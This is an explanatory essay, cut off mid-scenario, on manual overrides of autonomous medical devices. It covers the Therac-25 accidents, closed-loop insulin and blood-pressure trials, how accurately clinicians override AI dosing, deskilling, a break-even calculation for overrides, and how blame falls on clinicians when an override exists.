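For ventilators, a patent on USPTO.report proposes that standby should begin only after staff confirm it and the machine detects that the patient is disconnected. The ventilator would then keep checking for reconnection. This design is aimed at the situation NHS England described, but a patent describes an idea without testing it. A comparable safeguard on an infusion pump would let nurses prepare the new settings while the old rate continues.

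### The Therac-25 and the routine use of "proceed"

When people use an override many times a day, they may stop treating it as a sign that something is wrong. The best-known example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

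The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, with about 100 times the current used in electron treatment. A filter then evened out and greatly weakened the X-rays before they reached the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the high-current beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

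An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), didn't duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. Its 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors.

When the Therac-25 detected a problem, it could suspend the treatment, which required a complete reset, or pause it. After a pause, the operator could press P, for "proceed", and continue with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development.

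Pauses were common, and according to *The Operator Interface*, a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Most posed no danger, and an operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she no longer took much notice of them. She had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She corrected the mistake within seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software did not detect the change. The screen showed electron treatment and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam was still set for X-rays. When the operator turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested.

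To the operator, pressing P must have looked like finishing an incomplete treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

A typical single dose in radiotherapy is about 200 rads. The doses below are estimates, and some come from later attempts to reproduce the fault.

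| Accident | Estimated dose in rads | Use of the P key | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Unknown | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000 to 17,000 | Four times | Died of cancer; would have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Unknown, probably much lower than in 1987 | Unknown | Needed surgery and skin grafts; survived with minor disability |
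| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | 16,500 to 25,000 | Once | Became paralysed in three limbs; died of complications after five months |
| Tyler, Texas, April 1986 | About 25,000 | None reported | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| Yakima, Washington, January 1987 | 8,000 to 10,000 | Once | Died of complications in April, while also terminally ill with cancer |

Pressing the P key made some of these accidents worse. In the second Yakima accident, AECL estimated that each attempt delivered 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so pressing P roughly doubled the dose. In Hamilton, the display read "no dose" after every attempt, which gave the operator a reason to keep trying. But P could only continue a treatment already started, and there is no report that the operator pressed it in the second Tyler accident, which killed the patient.

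The Therac-25 accidents are weaker evidence about taking over from an autonomous device, because the machine delivered a treatment that a person had entered and didn't adjust it to the patient's response. Pressing P was closer to an alert override than to a takeover, since it dismissed a warning and let the machine continue. A better emergency stop would hardly have helped in Tyler, where the machine delivered the dose in under a second. The operators were following normal practice with a display that misled them, so the accidents don't show that they were careless.

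In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment and require a reset, so that operators couldn't resume by pressing P. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. A compulsory reset might have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst of radiation, but not the initial one.

Preventing the first burst required protection that didn't depend on the same software. The Therac-20 had the same editing bug, but it also had independent protective circuits. When new students at the University of Chicago edited treatment settings in unusual ways, they blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers, sometimes three times a week, but the circuits kept the beam off and nobody was hurt.

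After the later accidents, AECL agreed to make the machine suspend treatment after dose malfunctions and display clearer messages. It also added a hardware circuit that, Leveson and Turner explain, stops the beam after one dangerous pulse. Previously, the software stopped the beam only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. AECL's quality manager said that changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the second Yakima accident, but the hospital's machine didn't have them yet. Thirty years later, Leveson warns in *The Therac-25* that software now often controls the remaining hardware backups, which makes them less independent.

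Designers of autonomous pumps could repeat the problem with routine messages. In another York example, the pump is 70% confident that a patient needs a different insulin scale, so it makes the change and displays an "uncertainty marker". The marker could help a nurse decide what to check, but if it appears dozens of times a shift and the pump is nearly always right, nurses will probably learn to ignore it. A compulsory reset wouldn't suit every device either, because delaying radiotherapy for a few minutes does little harm, but a patient on a ventilator can't wait that long.

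### When the device works against the clinician

In the first Tyler accident, the operator saw her correction on the screen, but the Therac-25 didn't fully carry it out. As a temporary fix, AECL sent hospitals a letter meant to stop operators from making such corrections. It told them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch underneath with tape, so operators had to re-enter the whole prescription after any mistake. The FDA objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or the danger.

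A more recent fault in the Novum IQ has a similar effect. According to an FDA alert, the pump may deliver too little when staff more than double the flow rate, whether by changing the setting or giving an extra dose. The shortfall depends partly on how long the pump has been running at the lower rate. A nurse who raises the rate because a patient is getting worse may conclude that the drug isn't working, even though the patient hasn't received the full amount.

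An automatic controller might make up part of this shortfall by raising the rate further when it detected that the patient wasn't responding. But its record of the drug delivered would then be too high, and a clinician who took over would start from the wrong figure.

A closed-loop device can also counteract a clinician's action when every part of it is working, as when a pump cuts its own rate after a nurse gives insulin from a separate syringe. The nurse could reasonably read this as a fault and give more insulin. The pump could let staff enter the separate dose and could also display a message explaining its response, such as "rate reduced because blood sugar is falling". For faults like the Novum's, the pump would need to measure its actual output and display that next to the rate staff have set. The Tyler operator would have needed a similar comparison between the treatment shown on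 the screen and the machine's actual setup.

### Who may override, and who does the work afterwards?

A hospital with autonomous pumps has to decide whether any nurse may switch one to manual. If only specially trained staff may do it, a nurse on a night shift could lose time looking for a colleague. If any nurse may, some will take over without being able to run the treatment by hand. Sujan and colleagues suggest that hospitals might create the role of AI nurse specialist. A specialist could help with training and difficult cases but couldn't be at every bedside when an alarm sounds.

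Some hospitals have avoided the question by leaving automatic control off. In a talk summarised in *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020*, Andjela Drincic of the University of Nebraska Medical Center said that closed-loop insulin systems were best used in manual mode in hospital because of limits in the technology and in hospital systems. *Technology in the management of diabetes in hospitalised adults*, a 2024 review, reports that regulators had approved the systems it covers for outpatient use only.

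A 2023 pilot trial, *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients*, was more encouraging. Eighteen patients on ordinary wards used a closed-loop system for 96 days in total. The system ran in automated mode for a median of 95% of the time, and nobody had severe low blood sugar, though the trial had no comparison group. The remaining 5% is a little over an hour a day, so even with a system that works well, a nurse may start a shift with a pump in manual mode.

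That nurse needs to know why a colleague took over, what the patient has received outside the pump, and what has to happen before automatic control resumes. Sujan and colleagues ask designers to consider when a pump should hand over, to whom, with what information and by what means. These questions also make sense for a handover between nurses. In one of their examples, the pump predicts that it won't be able to control a patient's blood sugar, so it sounds an alarm and puts an alert on the electronic health record. The nurse on the next shift won't have heard the alarm but can still find the alert.

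Every override also adds documentation. In the verbal-order scenario, the nurse has to override the pump and the doctor has to deal with reminders, perhaps while treating someone else. The pump could record the time, rate and user automatically, so that staff only had to add the reason, which the next nurse needs to know to judge whether it is safe to switch automatic control back on.

Most of the extra work comes from running the treatment. Marks and colleagues expect automation to reduce how often staff interact with a device, but people have to step in when the automatic mode stops. If a hospital has used the saved time to give each nurse more patients, fewer nurses are available to do that work. Suppose controlling insulin by hand takes five minutes per patient each hour. One pump in manual would add an hour of work to a 12-hour shift, which a nurse could probably manage. If a software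 fault put six pumps into manual at once, the ward would lose half an hour of nursing time every hour until someone fixed it.

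## Do clinicians override at the right moments, and do patients benefit?

A manual override protects a patient only if the clinician notices that the device is wrong and acts before the patient is harmed. It can harm the patient if the clinician overrides a device that was right. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, often with software that only gives advice.

### Noticing a dangerous dose

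In a simulated intensive-care ward at Imperial College London, physicians caught most of the dangerous doses that an AI system appeared to recommend. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each treated six simulated cases of sepsis, with a mannequin as the patient. The physician examined the mannequin, read the chart and the monitor, and chose the next hour's doses of fluid and noradrenaline (norepinephrine). A screen then showed the AI's recommendation, and the physician could change the doses.

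The researchers had made up the six recommendations. Four were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a steep rise in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians' responses to advice are only indirect evidence of how they would override an autonomous device, but one question came close to testing this. Physicians were asked whether they would stop a recommendation that was about to be carried out automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that figure includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the dose, but an autonomous pump would keep infusing until that colleague arrived.

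The study found no clear predictor of which physicians would catch the errors. Physicians with at least five years in intensive care stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and those with less experience stopped 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither experience of AI research nor the gap between a physician's own first dose and the group's average made a detectable difference. But junior physicians asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%), which made up for the errors they didn't stop themselves. With only 38 physicians, the study could have missed a moderate effect of seniority.

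Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 physicians, half of the group. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with about 960 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 700. But they didn't look noticeably more at the explanations on the screen, or go back to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin to find out what was wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the physicians rated the explanations as useful (3.2 out of 4 on average), but their ratings of each type didn't match how much they looked at it. The English hospital staff who had asked for feedback from their imaginary pump might well praise such a display without using it much. The sample was too small to rule out a real difference, though.

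In one of the two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the bedside nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

The 83% is probably too high for a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, nobody was in a hurry, and the researchers asked about every recommendation. An autonomous pump changes its rate without prompting a clinician to review the change, and a slowly drifting sensor produces doses that look almost right. However, the physicians were at a disadvantage because they couldn't watch the patient's response over several hours.

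The 29% stop rate for safe recommendations matters just as much. Physicians stopped about 44 of the 152 safe recommendations and about 63 of the 76 unsafe ones, so roughly two in five stops were of a safe dose. Not all of these stops would have hurt a patient. Nobody knows the best dose in sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely, so a physician who stopped a safe dose might have given another that was equally safe.

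A later experiment reflects better on clinicians. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 US critical-care physicians to make six complex decisions. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

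So physicians can improve on a weak system, at least in the cases where it is weakest. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendations helped by prompting physicians to reconsider their own assessment. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time. An autonomous pump that changes the rate without alerting anyone would not prompt physicians to reconsider.

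Many clinicians seem to judge whether the machine is wrong by whether it agrees with them. In Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues' *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (2024), a small pilot study at three London hospitals, staff preferred AI suggestions that matched their own views. A junior doctor on a night shift would follow the system only if it agreed with them and seemed sensible. A senior nurse couldn't see why it kept a small dose of a blood-pressure drug running after the patient had reached the target.

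Checking whether a dose is surprising catches gross errors with little effort, but a system that improves on clinicians' decisions must sometimes differ from them. A nurse who overrides every surprising dose would prevent the pump's mistakes but also lose most of its advantage.

### Watching a ventilator that adjusts itself

Buehler, Herling and colleagues (2021), in *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses*, studied nurses' attention to a real closed-loop ventilator, which automatically adjusted the oxygen, the pressure left in the lungs between breaths and the volume of air per minute. At University Hospital Zurich, 28 nurses wore eye-tracking glasses for about an hour each while caring for a patient on the ventilator.

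The nurses spent a median of 13% of the time looking at the ventilator. They looked mostly at the ordinary settings and at numbers such as breathing rate and peak pressure, and paid little attention to the two panels for the automatic functions.

Sixteen of the nurses had used this mode for more than a year. They looked at the oxygen panel for longer than the 12 nurses who were newer to it, and were less afraid of making mistakes with the ventilator. But both groups gave the mode similar, middling scores for safety, with medians of 3 and 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 7.

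Buehler and colleagues suggest that nurses watch the familiar numbers because these are easier to interpret, or because nurses don't fully trust the new mode. Watching the numbers is a reasonable way to check a ventilator, since they reflect what the patient is receiving. However, a rising oxygen fraction can be the only sign that a patient is getting worse, and it appears on one of the panels that nurses seldom looked at.

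The study can't show whether the nurses would have missed anything, because no emergency happened during the recordings and the researchers introduced no faults. They also analysed only glances at the ventilator, and a nurse looking at the patient may be doing something more useful.

### Keeping the skill to take over

A nurse who spots a problem must still be able to treat the patient by hand, and some of the English hospital staff feared that automation would erode this ability. The best-known measurement of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the video as a doctor examines the bowel. The doctor still steers the instrument and makes every decision, so this evidence about autonomous devices is also indirect.

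A review from October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Doctors who had grown used to the software may have become less watchful without it. But the study wasn't randomised and covered only a few months in one country, so a change in season or in the mix of patients might also explain the drop.

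A larger trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
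| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their rate was almost the same as at the start once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03), though the unadjusted rate was higher. So they seem to have neither learned from the software nor lost skill by using it. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly at any stage.

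The Norwegian trial does not rule out a small drop in detection. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed could plausibly have been from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The Polish study's estimate, 31% lower, lies outside that range, but the two studies counted different growths, so the comparison is rough. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

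Learning with computer-aided detection software may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with the software did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Deskilling is therefore possible but far from certain in colonoscopy. An autonomous insulin pump could cause more of it, because a nurse might not set a rate by hand for months, whereas a doctor using polyp software still practises nearly the whole task at every examination. A hospital could check this fairly easily by having nurses run a simulated infusion by hand before the pumps arrive and again six months later.

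### Acting in time

Even a skilled clinician may act too late. *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control*, a 2009 study of several intensive-care units, examined software that calculated insulin doses from repeated blood sugar measurements. Measurements taken more than 12 minutes late contributed to 67% of low blood sugar episodes. The danger was greatest when blood sugar was falling by more than 3.3 millimoles per litre an hour. At that rate, a patient at the bottom of the target range, 4.4, would fall to about 3.7 in 12 minutes.

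A pump with its own sensor avoids this delay, which is a good argument for closed-loop control. But when a clinician takes over, the patient again depends on a busy person acting on time.

Automation may also make clinicians slower to realise that something is wrong. Desebbe, Rinehart and Van der Linden (2022), in *Control of Postoperative Hypotension Using a Closed-Loop System for Norepinephrine Infusion*, tested a blood-pressure controller on patients just after heart surgery. They warn that bedside staff may take longer to recognise a problem such as blood loss or a failing heart, because the controller keeps the pressure on target while the norepinephrine dose rises.

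This warning isn't based on measured takeover times, because nobody took over from the controller during the trial. A simulator study could easily measure the delay by starting a hidden bleed and timing how long nurses take to recognise it with the controller on and with manual control. The manual group should include nurses who normally work with the controller, since they would have to take over.

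### Leaving the device alone

The CREATE trial in New Zealand tested an open-source, closed-loop insulin system in 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes. The system uses a phone app to read a glucose sensor and control an insulin pump. In *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes*, Burnside, Haitana and colleagues (2023) spoke to ten of the participants, five of them children, and to members of their families. Some admitted that they had overridden the system whenever they doubted it, and said that in hindsight this was counterproductive.

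Participants had these doubts partly because they did not know how the system worked. When they ate something sweet to treat low blood sugar and entered it, the app counted that carbohydrate in its next insulin recommendation, which could look like a mistake. Their trust grew as they watched the system work, as it had for the British users in Lawton and colleagues' study.

Two adults who needed a lot of insulin overrode the system indirectly, by entering carbohydrates they hadn't eaten so that it would give them more insulin. A log would record these entries as meals, so a researcher counting overrides would miss them. One teenager preferred to give insulin through the pump instead of the app, and left the trial after three months.

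Ten interviews can't show how often overriding does harm. The participants themselves judged overriding "counterproductive", but they could hardly know when an override had prevented a dangerous low. They were patients and parents, and nurses who know a patient less well could be wrong more often.

In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, a 2012 study of critically ill patients, software recommended an insulin rate and a time for the next blood glucose measurement, and nurses could choose differently. Logs show that nurses overrode 23 of 194 recommendations (12%), lowering the insulin 15 times and raising it 8 times. One nurse lowered the rate from the recommended 6 units an hour to 3 and planned to measure again after two hours instead of three.

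The nurses mostly gave less insulin than advised, probably because low blood sugar can harm a patient within minutes, while moderately high blood sugar does harm slowly. They were refusing advice rather than taking over from a device, but their choices suggest that nurses who disagree with a machine about insulin lean towards lower doses.

A count of overrides doesn't show whether the nurses were right. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is 7 mmol/L two hours after a nurse halves the insulin rate. On the full rate it might have been 6, which would have been fine, or 3, which would have been dangerous. The log records only the 7. To judge the override, researchers would need to estimate what the full rate would have done, perhaps with a computer model fitted to the patient's earlier readings. They would need to do this for many overrides, including those that turned out badly.

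Too little human judgement can put patients at risk. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* (2008) describes a unit where a new protocol improved blood sugar control but increased the risk of low blood sugar. The unit changed the protocol from "binding" to "guiding" and encouraged nurses to compare it with their own assessment. It also advised them to measure blood sugar at least every two hours unless it was truly stable. Because the unit made both changes together, any later improvement could have come from the extra measurements alone.

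Evidence on automated oxygen is even more limited. Wilinska and colleagues' survey of Polish newborn units covered workload and reliance on the system, but not whether infants did better or worse after staff overrode it.

### Automatic against manual control

Trials that compare automatic with manual treatment give a better idea of what patients lose when a clinician takes over needlessly. *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* reports on 30 patients having abdominal surgery. Desebbe and colleagues randomised 40 heart-surgery patients in Lyon and analysed 37 of them over two hours in intensive care. *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support* (Boughton, Bally and colleagues, 2019) reports on 43 patients fed by tube or drip on ordinary wards in Cambridge and Bern. The pressures in the table are mean arterial pressures,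 the average over a heartbeat.

| Patients | Share of time | Automatic | Manual or usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| During abdominal surgery | More than 10% below the patient's usual pressure | 1.6% | 15.4% |
| | Below 65 mmHg | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| After heart surgery | Below 65 mmHg | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| | On target, 65 to 75 mmHg | 95% | 66% |
| | Above 75 mmHg with the drug still running | 3.2% | 20.6% |
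| On wards, with tube or drip feeding | Blood sugar on target, 5.6 to 10.0 mmol/L | 68.4% | 36.4% |

In Lyon, patients had low blood pressure for about 15 minutes of the two hours with manual control and for less than two minutes with the controller. Both groups received about the same total amount of norepinephrine. The controller did better mainly because it could keep adjusting the infusion rate. It changed the rate 581 times in a typical patient, while the nurses, who were each looking after two or three patients, changed it 13 times.

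The insulin trial found a similar advantage over a period of days. The pump recalculated the insulin rate every 12 minutes without information about meals or feeds, and kept patients' blood sugar in the target range for nearly eight more hours a day than usual care did. Neither group had severe low blood sugar.

A clinician who switches off a working controller for no good reason can expect worse control. For a patient like those in Lyon, two hours of needless manual treatment would mean roughly 12 more minutes of low blood pressure, which may do little harm to most patients. Desebbe and colleagues found no difference in complications or length of stay, and they didn't expect one with so few patients and only two hours of treatment. Patients in the automatic group lost less blood, but the researchers treat that as a finding to test in later studies.

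The Lyon trial also provides little evidence about patients who need rescuing from the controller. Clinicians could override the controller at any time, and staff kept a second infusion line ready, but nobody used the override or the second line. One of the researchers, who knew the system well, was present for every patient on automatic control. The trial excluded people with severe heart-rhythm problems, weak hearts or poor kidney function, and dropped a patient who needed a second blood-pressure drug. Several of the researchers also had a financial interest in closed-loop systems.

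Twenty patients without an override are too few to show that overrides are almost never necessary. If 14% of such patients needed one during the two hours, a group of 20 would still have none about one time in 20. Clinicians could also have missed an error, although the steady blood pressures make that unlikely.

More importantly, none of these trials tested a controller without an override. In Lyon, one group had automatic control with an override, and the other had manual treatment. Showing what the override itself contributes would require comparing the same controller with and without it, probably in a simulator.

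### When an override pays

A rough calculation with hypothetical numbers shows the trade-off between the benefits and risks of overriding. Suppose a device makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. Clinicians catch 60% of the errors and wrongly override 5% of the correct decisions.

The device then makes 100 errors, and clinicians catch 60 of them. It also makes 9,900 correct decisions, and clinicians override 495 of those. For every error they catch, they disturb good treatment 8.25 times. Overriding therefore pays only if a caught error averts more than 8.25 times the harm that a needless override causes. As a formula:

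break-even ratio = (share of decisions that are correct × share of those wrongly overridden) ÷ (share that are errors × share of those caught)

= (0.99 × 0.05) ÷ (0.01 × 0.60) = 0.0495 ÷ 0.006 = 8.25

Whether 8.25 is a high threshold depends on the treatment. If the error is a tenfold overdose of insulin and a needless override causes a few minutes of slightly high blood sugar, overriding is clearly worthwhile. If the device's errors are small and taking over leads to an hour of poor blood pressure control, overriding probably isn't worthwhile.

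A late override is harder to justify. If half of the harm from an error has already happened when the clinician takes over, the full harm of the error has to be 16.5 times that of a needless override for taking over to be worthwhile.

The device's error rate matters most. In the table, clinicians still catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 5% of correct decisions.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Errors caught per 10,000 decisions | Correct decisions overridden | Break-even ratio |
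|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 83 |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 8.25 |
| 5% | 300 | 475 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 400 | 0.33 |

These rows could describe four different devices or one pump at different moments. On a quiet night with a new sensor, perhaps one in a thousand of the pump's decisions is wrong, and a nurse who overrides on a vague suspicion will usually make things worse. If the patient is sweating and confused while the screen shows normal blood sugar, the chance that the pump is wrong might be 20% or more. Overriding is then worthwhile even if a needless override does nearly three times as much harm as catching an error prevents.

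In the Imperial College simulation, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, so most stops were justified. If physicians behaved the same way with a device that was wrong only 1% of the time, they would stop about 35 safe doses for every unsafe one. They would probably become less suspicious of such a device, so they would make fewer needless stops but miss more errors.

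So it's risky to change one number and assume the others stay the same. If a device's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1% and clinicians paid less attention as a result, they might catch 30% of errors instead of 60%, and the break-even ratio would be about 167 instead of 83. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State News, 2025) reports on researchers who want hospitals and other high-stakes workplaces to test people and algorithms together when the technology performs well, moderately and poorly. These tests would show how the share of errors clinicians catch changes with the quality of the device.

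The calculation also treats each decision as separate, but real errors occur in series. A drifting sensor causes one bad dose after another, and a single takeover can end them all. A needless switch to manual can also last for hours. Counting episodes therefore makes more sense than counting single decisions for a controller that changes the rate hundreds of times in two hours. In Lyon, wrongly overriding 5% of the changes would have meant about 29 overrides per patient, but the staff made none.

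Clinicians are more likely to override correctly if they check first, when the patient's condition allows it. A nurse who doubts an insulin pump can test the patient's blood with a glucose meter, and one who doubts a blood pressure reading can use a cuff. If such checks cut wrong overrides from 5% to 1% of correct decisions, the break-even ratio in the original example would fall from 8.25 to 1.65, while catching 90% of errors instead of 60% would lower it only to 5.5. With a drug that acts within minutes, though, a slow check could use up the time the nurse needs to take over.

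## Who is held responsible when an override exists?

An override can change whom people blame for an accident, even if nobody used it. Clinicians want overrides partly because they expect to be held responsible for the patient anyway, but having one may give others another reason to blame them.

### Blame for a control nobody used

*The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiments. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes them in detail for the American Council on Science and Health. All the experiments were online surveys about imaginary products and accidents, so they measure opinions about blame, not what courts decide.

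Ninety-seven Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10% more. Most wanted the override, even though they had read that autonomous cars had a better driving record than human drivers, arrived sooner and had less wear.

In Norway, 136 people read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035. The car is safer than a human driver, but it swerves into traffic and hits another car, badly injuring both drivers. Half read that the car could only drive itself. The others read that it also had a manual mode, but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Everyone used 7-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their own anger, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer were.

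Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode, even though the owner wasn't driving in either version. They considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner, but less so when the car had a manual mode. People who owned cars with some self-driving features answered the same way.

Three similar surveys covered surgery, X-rays and investing. In one story, a robot surgeon removing a cancerous prostate mistakes a healthy artery for a tumour, and the patient dies. In another, an AI radiologist mistakes an early cancer for healthy tissue. When there was a manual mode, participants again put more of the blame on the human and less on the manufacturer or hospital, though these still received the larger share. The surgical story is closest to an autonomous medical device because the robot acts on the patient.

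In the last experiment, 454 Americans read about a self-driving car that injures a child. Participants blamed the person more when the car had a manual mode, even when they knew that the car made fewer mistakes than people do. The manual mode also made them more likely to think that the person had helped to cause the accident and could have prevented it, and both beliefs were associated with more blame.

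There is some reason to judge this way, since someone who can prevent an accident has a responsibility that a mere passenger lacks. But Arnestad and colleagues report extra blame even for people who had no time to take over or weren't able to, which is hard to justify. The results also may not fully apply to a hospital ward. The car's owner bought it and chose the mode, while a nurse may have chosen neither the pump nor its settings. But watching the patient is part of a nurse's job, which could make observers harsher.

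### When the machine hands over

People seem to judge a person more severely when a machine, rather than another human, has passed control to them. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, asked people eligible for jury service about a crash in a partly self-driving car and a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm's help. Participants put most of the fault on the person who had received control, even when that person had almost no chance of performing well. When one human had handed control to another, participants divided the fault equally.

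Participants assigned more fault to whichever party they saw as more capable of moral choice, which helps explain why they blamed the machine so much less. In a final study, teaching people about handovers seemed to partly correct this bias.

Earlier experiments on cars with two drivers, one human and one automated, found a similar pattern. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants blamed whichever driver had made the only error, but blamed the human more when both had made errors.

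Avery's participants blamed the human most, while Arnestad and colleagues' participants considered the manufacturer more liable. The studies differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the different results is that the human in Avery's study had just received control. If so, a nurse could be blamed more when a pump sounds an alarm and switches to manual shortly before a patient collapses than when it stays in automatic mode throughout.

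A similar case occurred on the road in 2018. According to Avery, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian after handing control to its safety driver at the last second. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide.

### The clinician as a "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians may absorb legal liability for systems whose decisions they did little to shape, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, declares himself "a potential liability sink".

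The paper is mainly about software that advises doctors, so its evidence about autonomous devices is indirect. In its example, a system recommends starting insulin, and the doctor can accept the recommendation or decide alone. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice may make them doubt their own judgement. Yet guidance from the National Health Service in England leaves the final decision to a professional, who may be legally accountable for it.

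In England and Wales, an injured patient could sue the manufacturer, but would have to identify and prove a defect in the product, which is slow and expensive with software that is hard to inspect. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. Under a rule called vicarious liability, the employer usually pays, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault. The clinician can try to recover money from the developer, unless a contract rules that out.

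The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs product claims, also appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. This matters less for an insulin pump, whose software comes inside a physical product. The bigger problem for a pump is that liability under the Act depends on the product's condition when it was supplied, so the Act may not cover a fault that arises from a later update or from what the pump has learned on the ward.

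Although the clinician is the easiest person to sue, the patient still has to show that the clinician was negligent. But a clinician who wins may have spent years under suspicion. Lawton and colleagues also point out that clinicians involved in patient harm can suffer depression and post-traumatic stress even when the organisation was responsible.

### Someone has to answer for the patient

Many clinicians would say that responsibility for a patient can't be passed to a machine or divided so widely that nobody is responsible. An opinion piece on the doctors' website KevinMD (2026) says that "responsibility never transfers to software" and that liability doesn't either.

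*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) supports this view more carefully, arguing that doctors have the authority to decide because it helps them serve the patient, not because they are entitled to it for its own sake. Someone who holds power over a vulnerable person for that person's benefit should have to answer for how they use it. A clinician who demands an override should therefore accept responsibility for it, because that duty justifies having the power.

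The same essay sets three conditions for exercising that authority alongside AI: enough information about the system and its output, the skill to use them, and the freedom to depart from the system's advice for good reason. An override provides the third. If the clinician lacks the other two, the argument for holding them responsible is much weaker.

In *An interdisciplinary perspective on AI-supported decision making in medicine*, Ammeling, Aubreville and colleagues use a test they trace to Aristotle, in which moral responsibility requires both knowledge and control. They think a doctor who uses diagnostic software largely keeps control, because the software supplies one piece of evidence among several. They worry more about an opaque system that decides by itself, since then perhaps no person meets both conditions. An autonomous pump is closer to that kind of system than to diagnostic software.

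### An overdose while the nurse is elsewhere

As in the earlier example, a drifting sensor makes an insulin pump give too much insulin. This time the nurse could stop the pump but is with another patient, and returns to find the first patient unconscious.

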